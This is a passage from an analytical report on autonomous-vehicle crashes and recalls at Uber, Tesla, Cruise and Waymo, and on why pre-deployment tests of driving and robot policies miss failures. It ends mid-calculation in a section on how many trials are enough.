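By rough calculation, if the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software predicted the collision, it would have hit the pedestrian at just under 30 kilometres per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to reach, which increased the stopping distance from 19 metres per second from 26 to about 39 metres. With this limit, the car would have hit her at about 50 kilometres per hour or more even without the one-second wait. The limit was about as harmful as the delay, and Uber later quadrupled the permitted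 rate of build-up.

The Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If the brakes had responded instantly, full braking at the last moment would in theory have stopped it after 21 metres, just short of the pedestrian. But the car had already covered 85 of the 107 metres before any of the emergency rules applied, so the failed predictions were mainly responsible for the crash.

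### The safety driver, and two Tesla drivers

Uber's rules for emergencies depended on a driver watching the road. The NTSB found that the driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

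The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one in autumn 2017 and rarely checked video from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB also listed poor state oversight and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs. The investigators expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so they concentrated on the safeguards that should have caught them. Their emphasis on the driver therefore does not mean that the software worked acceptably.

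This kind of inattention is a predictable result of automation. The driver had completed the same loop 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB cites research on "automation complacency" showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. A safety driver may therefore pay less attention as the software improves.

In May 2016 near Williston, Florida, and in March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, drove into the sides of lorries crossing the road. Neither car braked, and both Tesla drivers died. Mobileye, which had supplied the 2016 car's camera software, said afterwards that emergency braking systems of that generation could respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane but not to one crossing from the side. This was a known limit of the design, and lorries crossing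 main roads are not rare. The NTSB listed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause of the Williston crash, and it reached a similar conclusion about Delray Beach.

### Two Waymo cars and the same towed pickup

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, with the pickup angled behind it and sticking out into the lane to the right. The Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

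Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. The Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* reports that neither car had a passenger. It quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. The cars had detected the pickup but wrongly predicted where it would go.

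Waymo has not explained the error any further, but the software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing. Suppose a pickup is towed along the road at 10 metres per second with its body turned 15 degrees to one side. If it were driving where it pointed, it would move sideways at 10 × sin 15°, or about 2.6 metres per second, and leave a lane 3.6 metres wide in about 1.4 seconds. A car behind it whose software predicted this might drive into the pickup, because a towed pickup can stay in the lane at the same angle indefinitely.

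Engineers can write the assumption that a vehicle goes where it points into a motion model by hand. A neural network can also learn it from recordings, because it holds for almost every vehicle on the road. The learned assumption would be a shortcut that fails on a towed vehicle. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in its filing and did not state whether the predictor was learned.

Of these cases, this one best fits the idea of a rare situation missing from the training data. Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", and both the tow truck's position and the pickup's angle were unusual. But rarity protected the fleet less than it would protect human drivers, because every Waymo car with the same software was likely to make the same mistake, while a second person may well judge a strange load correctly after the first misjudges it. The first collision also did not prevent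 the second, which happened a few minutes later.

Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall on 16 February. The filing does not describe how the new software predicts the motion of towed vehicles, so it is unclear whether Waymo retrained a model or wrote a special rule. The company later recalled its software for other kinds of errors.

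### The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the crash ended Cruise's driverless service in the city.

Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither firm was independent in the way the NTSB is. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the published annex has many redactions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report and annex into a single timeline and disputes some of their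 conclusions.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Response of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's point to a collision | None |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Continues at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 m ahead | None |
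| −0.25 | She lies in front of the car | Starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car has stopped for less than a tenth of a second | Sets off to pull over |
| 5.8 | The wheels are turning at different speeds | Begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m | |

According to Koopman, the software that predicted other people's movements used machine learning, and its first prediction, that the pedestrian would leave the car's lane before the car arrived, was correct. The planning software then checked whether her path or the Nissan's would cross the car's own path, but not whether she and the Nissan would collide. Both predicted paths were available nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, but the car had no step that compared them and slowed it down as a precaution.

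Analysts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided her. Exponent concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But Exponent also calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. Koopman stresses this result and adds that the car should not have been speeding up. It accelerated from about 9 to 22 kilometres per hour while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

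The dragging had a different cause. After an impact, Cruise's software selected either an emergency stop or the less drastic response of pulling over to the outermost lane, depending on where the car had been hit. It determined this from the last tracked position of the object. The pedestrian was lying so low that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, off to one side, so the software registered a side impact and selected the pull-over response. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

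Better recognition of pedestrians might not have helped at this stage. Exponent explains that after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian, so its response did not change when it stopped classifying her as one. A correct response required her position, which the software had wrong. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

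The car eventually stopped because of a general check on its own condition. Her body was holding the car back, so one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, and the software switched to a degraded mode that brought the car to a halt. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The check responded only to the car's abnormal movement, so it worked without identifying a person or an accident.

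Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said that the car would have remained stationary after the collision if it had had the update. The recall addressed the car's behavior after an impact but not how it predicted one.

### Whether more data would have prevented the crashes

The exact sequence of events in the San Francisco crash was rare, and it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case", and staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" for the idea that the car should have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. But a driver does not need experience of that sequence to know what to do afterwards. Exponent writes that an alert person would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

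Neither Exponent nor the NTSB found a hardware fault or software malfunction that explained the crash it investigated. Koopman calls this kind of failure, in which a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, a "functional insufficiency", a term from an international safety standard. More training data can correct a learned part of such a design but can't restore a tracking history that another part discards.

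Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking active. Uber had switched this braking off while its own system was driving. In the simulation, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 16 kilometres per hour before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and was testing its own product, so the result is probably optimistic. But in an independent track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

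Uber had switched the Volvo system off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash. It could therefore have had a working backup without collecting more driving data for its own software.

Uber also ran the crash through its revised software. The new version labelled the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation cannot show how much each change contributed, because the new version recognised her better, kept her tracking history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. Better recognition, perhaps from more data, may have been enough by itself, because the old software could have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

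Defenders of the edge-case explanation could reply that a missing rule is much like a missing training example, since both mean the developers failed to anticipate a situation. A policy trained end to end on enough near-misses might also learn a general caution around pedestrians without anyone writing a rule for it. This argument is reasonable for Phoenix, where the prediction failed for one unusual vehicle. It is weaker for Tempe and San Francisco, where the cars could have responded safely without understanding the situation. Uber's car could have slowed down for an object in the road whose label kept changing, and Cruise's could have stayed where it was after hitting something it had not identified.

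Cautious responses have drawbacks, which helps explain why the companies avoided them. A more cautious Uber car would have braked for many false alarms. Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. He argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff before moving again. Cruise's assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One assistant later recalled being able to see and hear the bumps.

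Koopman also thinks Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, since a person on board could have stopped the car before it dragged anyone. A safety driver probably would have done so, because the impact would have alerted even a distracted one. A safety driver would have been less likely to prevent the first collision. In Tempe, Uber's driver had a clear view of the pedestrian for more than five seconds but looked up only about one second before impact.

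## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026, and fixes that did not hold

Waymo called its cars' encounters with awkwardly towed pickups exceptionally rare, but its recent recalls mostly concern situations that drivers learn to handle early on, such as a school bus letting children off, a freeway lane closed with cones, or a police officer directing traffic. Incidents with school buses and closed lanes continued after Waymo updated the software in every affected car.

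Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA give exact dates and vehicle counts but explain each fault in only a sentence or two. In its reports on the school bus, flooded road and first freeway recalls, Waymo left the cause field blank. It did not disclose what data it had trained the software on, or whether its simulations had missed the faults.

### School buses and the August 2025 update

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and along the bus's whole left side.

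NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes one in which a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo car and was still in the road when the car passed a bus.

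The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025) wrote to the company for NHTSA's defects office in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and said its recent fixes were sufficient.

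Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble before the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and moved the car on.

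Programmers call this a regression, where an update breaks something that used to work. Waymo's first known case also dates from 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December. It knew of no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, issued between 25 September and 14 November.

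At two million miles a week, the cars covered about 14 million miles in those seven weeks, or roughly 1.2 million per citation. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take a century to drive 1.2 million miles. The citation rate per mile is low, but police don't catch every violation. Waymo also has not disclosed how many stopped school buses its cars encountered, so the failure rate per bus is unknown.

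Waymo's count of 12 citations includes only those it traced to this particular behaviour. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to a district official interviewed by CBS News and quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. Waymo's cars may therefore have been passing school buses for more than one reason from the start, in which case fixing only one cause would not have stopped all the violations.

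### How a new prediction can change an old decision

A simple model shows how an update to one part of the software can change behaviour that depends on another. Suppose that a car waiting for a school bus drives on if

p · B > q · L

Here p is the predicted probability that the car is blocking the bus, B is the penalty for blocking it, q is the probability that the bus's red lights or stop arm are active, and L is the penalty for passing the bus when they are. Waymo has not published such a rule, and the numbers that follow are invented.

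If B is 10, L is 4, and the software is certain that the lights are flashing (q = 1), the car waits as long as p stays below 0.4. If the old prediction method gave a p of 0.1 for a bus with children getting off, and the new one gives 0.5, the car now drives on, even though the penalties are unchanged and the software recognises the lights as well as before. The new method might even be more accurate on average across all traffic, so a team that tested it separately could have good reason to approve it.

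Engineers could fix this by correcting the predictions or by changing the priorities. Waymo told NHTSA that it had changed the priorities, so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer came before staying stopped for a bus with active signals. In the example, this would mean raising L to 100, and then no value of p could make the car drive on as long as q is 1.

But the repair depends on q. If the software wrongly classifies the lights as off, q is close to zero. The right-hand side is then also close to zero, however large the penalty, so almost any reason to move is enough.

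### A wrong answer from a remote worker

A similar incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after the update, but this time a person supplied the wrong information. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus had stopped to pick up students shortly before eight in the morning, in clear daylight, on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turn lane between them. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

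An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, where Waymo staff advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The software had therefore behaved correctly until it received the agent's answer. The repaired priority may have worked as designed, because it applies only to a bus with active signals, and the agent had just reported that the bus had none. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause, and its account does not cover what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or what the car would have done without a reply.

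If the agent wrongly answers "No", the car may drive past children who are about to cross, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer than it needs to. Waymo could therefore require more evidence for a "No", for example by asking a second agent or by keeping the car stopped while its own cameras still detect flashing lights.

Four human drivers illegally passed the bus that morning before the Waymo car did, and a fifth passed after it. Waymo's safety board also considered how often people illegally pass school buses when it decided on the December recall. These comparisons show that human drivers commit the same violation, but they don't explain why the Waymo car did. The human drivers may not have noticed the bus or may have chosen not to wait, whereas the Waymo car had stopped and then set off again on bad advice.

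### More incidents after the fix

Two days later, the Austin district reported another violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route. BGR reports that the district had already listed at least five violations after Waymo first assured it that the software was fixed. Some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query, numbered RQ26006 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*), covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess the remedy and try to find out what caused the later incidents.

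This is good evidence that the problem continued, but it does not show that the update achieved nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Nearly a year then passed before the query, including perhaps 36 weeks of school, four times as long as the faulty release was in wide use. If the weekly number of incidents had fallen by three quarters after the fix, about half of all incidents would still have come after it. Waymo's fleet also grew over that year. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of violations per school bus encountered, before and after the update.

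When it announced the recall, Waymo said that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" and acknowledged that the cars should have behaved better (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, promised that the company would keep analysing the cars' performance and making fixes. The updates could have improved performance without preventing the later incidents. But Waymo had also told NHTSA that it released the update after "successful validation", without describing the tests, and those tests evidently did not cover every way a car could still pass a stopped school bus.

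Two federal agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, are also investigating a crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo car struck and injured a child on 23 January 2026. Waymo reported the crash the same day, and NHTSA then opened its investigation, PE26001. Neither agency has linked the crash to the fault with school buses.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems because they tended to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

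The software had detected the danger, so better recognition alone would not have solved the problem. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle or an uncertain reading, and stopping on a fast road is also risky because a vehicle behind may not stop in time. A planner that weighs these risks can choose a compromise that is worse than either alternative, since a car that enters deep water slowly can still float or lose its grip. Waymo has not explained how its software reached the decision. The software might have underestimated the depth, or estimated it correctly and still given stopping too little priority.

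On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and map changes. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, describes the final remedy as still under development. The restrictions protect the cars only as well as Waymo can predict where water will collect, and a weather forecast would not predict flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

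### Three rounds of fixes for freeway work zones

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events of April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises Waymo's later recall documents, which describe the events of October and November.

| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
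|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Kept operating on freeways |
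| 9 November | Three more such incidents | Stopped all freeway driving in the United States and filed a new recall |

Despite the first repair, the Bay Area events came 29 days after the last Phoenix event. In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise signs at the ramps, while in the Bay Area they crossed a line of cones from the next lane. A repair aimed at closed ramps may have done little for a car already on the freeway.

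Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software may have failed to recognise the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. These explanations correspond to the two ways in which the right-hand side of the earlier inequality can be too small. Let q now be the probability that a lane is closed, and L the penalty for entering a closed lane. If the software misses the cones, q is too low. If it recognises them but L is small compared with the penalty for coming too close to a merging lorry, the car still moves into the closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who recalled that the car began to behave erratically near where the lanes merged, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

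The June update addressed both. Waymo said it improved work zone recognition, ranked work zones higher relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also arranged for remote staff to help more often if a car entered a work zone, which adds a safeguard but makes the cars more dependent on people like the agent in Novi. By 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts it as the company's sixth.

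About three months later the cars were entering closed lanes again. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles, among other things.

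The DMV pointed to two incidents. In one, three cars entered a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, so they may belong to the earlier group of eight incidents rather than the three of 9 November. In the other, highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 were slowing all the traffic behind them with a rolling roadblock, and a Waymo car tried to overtake. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the software detected a possible work zone, so the improvement would not have applied if there was no work zone near the roadblock.

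Waymo then stopped all freeway driving. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed the new recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. The company attributes the incidents to "unusual circumstances" and reports no collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). It was still working on a remedy.

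Lane closures are routine on freeways, and crews set them up in many different ways. The arrangement of cones and traffic may well have been unusual in each incident, but a driving system has to handle arrangements it has not encountered before. Eleven incidents in 40 days are hard to reconcile with a successful repair, even though the number of closures the cars passed safely is unknown.

All 13 spring incidents happened on three days, so they may reflect only a few closures that several cars handled badly in the same way. The June recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles, but the new one also includes the sixth generation. Any autumn incidents involving sixth-generation vehicles would be weaker evidence that the June update had failed.

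### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. According to Rivers, the cars failed to stay stopped, and this recall also appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before filing.

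If an officer tells a driver to wait and a passing lorry then hides the officer, the driver knows that the instruction still holds. Software that uses only its latest sensor readings may drive on as soon as the officer is hidden, because the traffic light is green. Waymo has not said whether this is what happened. If it is, the fault would resemble the loss of tracking history in Uber's software.

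The cars stopped for the school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and apparently for the officer, but then set off too early. Recognition was therefore not the main problem in these cases, and all three cars would have passed a test that checks only whether a car stops.

### Learned predictions and tuned priorities

Waymo's account of the school bus fault comes closest to identifying a learned component. The method for predicting other road users' intentions is probably a neural network, since Waymo has described a network in its system that makes such predictions. The decision to give way to priority vehicles is harder to classify. Engineers may have written it as a rule or set its weight by hand, or the system may have learned it from human drivers, who do move aside for buses. Waymo writes that the software "reasoned" that it should proceed, which could describe any of these.

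Engineers can change the priority directly if it is a written rule, and they can list the situations it applies to. If it came from training, they have to change the examples or the reward and retrain, which can also affect how the car behaves in situations that don't involve buses.

Giving one danger more priority can increase another. A car that gives too much weight to work zones may brake hard on an open freeway because of a few cones on the shoulder. If it never moves for a vehicle behind it while a school bus is loading, it may block an ambulance. Each recall report describes only the situation that went wrong, but Waymo has to choose a balance that works across all these situations.

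Waymo can point to advantages over human drivers. Its own monitoring identified the first school bus event, its engineers found the cause within about a month, and Waymo then corrected every car. The company also says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But fleet-wide updates also spread the August fault to thousands of cars within weeks. Waymo immediately responded to the problems with flooded roads and closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars away from them. This is safer than relying on an unproven update, but passengers lose the service, and it works only for dangers that Waymo can map or forecast.

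## Why tests before deployment missed the failures, and what mileage shows

Waymo validated its school bus fix before installing it, and the grasping policies of James and colleagues succeeded in nearly every simulated attempt before most of them did badly on real robots. Developers often test their policies on thousands of examples, but these tests can miss failures because a score can measure something other than good driving, very different policies can get the same score, and a short series of trials can easily miss a failure that happens once in fifty attempts.

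### Driving scores from recorded data

Open-loop testing compares a policy's outputs with recorded data. For driving, the recording usually contains the path a human driver took over the next few seconds, and the score is the average distance between the planned and the recorded positions, known as the L2 error:

L2 = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ p̂_t − p_t ‖

Here p̂_t is the planned position at time t, p_t is the recorded one, and T is the number of moments compared. The policy never drives, so its mistakes cannot lead it into new situations. In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions change what happens next, either in a simulator or on a road.

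Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared the two kinds of test and found that prediction error was not necessarily correlated with driving quality. Two models with identical error could drive very differently. For example, suppose two policies both set the front wheels wrong by one degree at every step. One alternates between left and right, so it goes nearly straight. The other always errs to the left, so a car with axles 2.7 metres apart, moving at 10 metres per second, is about 1.3 metres off course after two seconds unless something corrects it. Codevilla and colleagues also found that a better choice of recordings and error measure improved the correlation significantly, so open-loop scores still have some use.

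Researchers compared many later planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network that received the car's past path, speed and similar readings, but no camera images or lidar, so it could not detect other cars, pedestrians or the road. Its average L2 error was still about 20 percent lower than that of planners with full perception.

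For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a blind planner always predicts that it will keep going at that speed, reaching 10, 20 and 30 metres after one, two and three seconds. In 99 of 100 recordings this is exactly right. In the other one, a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared, reaching 8, 12 and 12.5 metres. The blind planner's predictions for that recording are wrong by 9.2 metres on average, but its average error over all 100 recordings is only 9 centimetres. A planner that brakes for the pedestrian but is usually off by 20 centimetres has more than twice the average error.

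In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that planners given both camera images and the car's own speed relied mostly on the speed and made little use of the images. They blame the simple traffic in nuScenes and the usual scores, which did not check whether a planned path stayed on the road, and they added a measure that does.

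*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that about 75 percent of nuScenes is simple, straight driving. In the paper's tests, setting the speed input of VAD, a well-known planner, to zero raised its L2 error by more than 800 percent. Part of that increase comes from the test itself, because any planner that uses speed sensibly would do worse if told that a moving car was standing still. But the paper's own planner processes the scene separately from the car's motion, and its performance fell much less under the same disturbance.

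The same researchers also tested on two newer benchmarks. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. NAVSIM is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing: it starts from real recordings, plays out the planned path for a few seconds and scores it for collisions and progress, but the other road users do not react. These tests have supplemented nuScenes more than replaced it, since the 2025 study still reports both kinds of score. Testing in CARLA also brings back the reality gap, because the images and the other drivers are simulated.

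Open-loop tests remain popular because they are cheap, repeatable and safe. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says it is still unclear whether these tests adequately reflect performance on the road, and proposes a new score that doesn't require detailed labels or predictions of other road users' movements.

### Policies that tie in testing and differ in use

Even a well-chosen score can fail to separate good policies from bad ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Held-out data are examples kept back from training, normally from the same source as the training examples.

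Suppose a policy decides how hard to brake from two cues, the closeness of the car ahead (x₁) and the brightness of its brake lights (x₂):

b = w₁ x₁ + w₂ x₂

If the two cues always have the same value in the recordings, any weights that add up to 1 give the same output. One training run might end with weights of 1 and 0, another with 0.5 and 0.5, and a third with 0 and 1. All three policies score the same on held-out recordings. Behind a lorry with broken brake lights, the brake-light cue x₂ is zero. The first policy then brakes fully, the second brakes half as hard as it should, and the third does not brake at all.

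The third policy has learned a shortcut, but the developers' test cannot show this, and the random numbers at the start of training may determine which of the three policies they get. Something similar may explain why Codevilla's two simulated drivers, trained with different random numbers, failed so differently in dense traffic. More held-out data from the same source would not help, because the developers need examples in which the cues conflict, and they have to think of the right cue first. Tests such as *LIBERO-Plus*, which move the camera or change the lighting, check for particular kinds of conflict.

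### Simulators as a test for real robot arms

Robot-arm developers often train policies on real recordings and would like to test them in simulation, because each real trial takes a person's time. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes for such tests. SimplerEnv's developers tuned the simulated arms to move like the real ones and put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. They then ran the same policies in simulation and in the real world, on a Google robot and on a smaller arm called WidowX.

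For this purpose the simulator does not have to predict each success rate exactly. It mainly has to put the policies in the right order, and a serious mistake in the order should count for more than a trivial one. SimplerEnv's developers therefore used a measure called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j ( |R_i − R_j| · v_ij )

N is the number of policies, R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and v_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed on the robot in 80, 50 and 45 percent of attempts. If they score 70, 30 and 40 percent in simulation, only the last two are in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 5 points. The MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5) / 3, or 3.3 points. If they instead score 50, 70 and 40 percent, the simulator ranks the best policy below one that is 30 points worse on the robot,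 and the MMRV is 20 points.

The developers also report the Pearson correlation, the measure Kadian and colleagues used for their sliding robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that this correlation can be unstable when the policies have similar real-world success rates, and that it does not directly show whether simulation ranks the policies in the right order. If three policies have true real-world success rates of 50, 51 and 52 percent, small random differences between trials can produce almost any correlation.

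SimplerEnv's scores also tracked how much performance different versions of RT-1, an earlier robot policy from Google, lost when the scene changed. But these policies were trained on real data, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The result may not hold for policies trained in the same simulator used to test them.

A success rate can also leave out the most important result. In one of the real comparisons, operators stopped testing a policy on drawers after two attempts because they thought it might damage the robot. In simulation, an arm can push too hard against a drawer without being damaged, and the attempt counts as an ordinary failure.

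### Comparing policies on real robots

*RoboArena* tests policies on real robots instead of in a simulator. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm, but each chose their own tasks and scenes instead of copying a standard setup. They ran two policies on the same task and judged which did better. After more than 600 such comparisons of seven policies, the researchers found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site.

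The variety makes it harder for a policy to do well by memorising one laboratory's table. Pairwise comparison also removes much of the effect of task difficulty, because both policies attempt the same task. But it only ranks the policies, and the best of the seven may still be too unreliable to use. There are also few comparisons per pair, about 29 if they are split evenly among the 21 possible pairs. A policy could win 17 of 29, or 59 percent, even if the two were equally good. Combining results across pairs helps, since two policies that have each been compared with a third can be compared indirectly.

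### How many trials are enough

A demonstration with 20 successes in 20 attempts looks convincing. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

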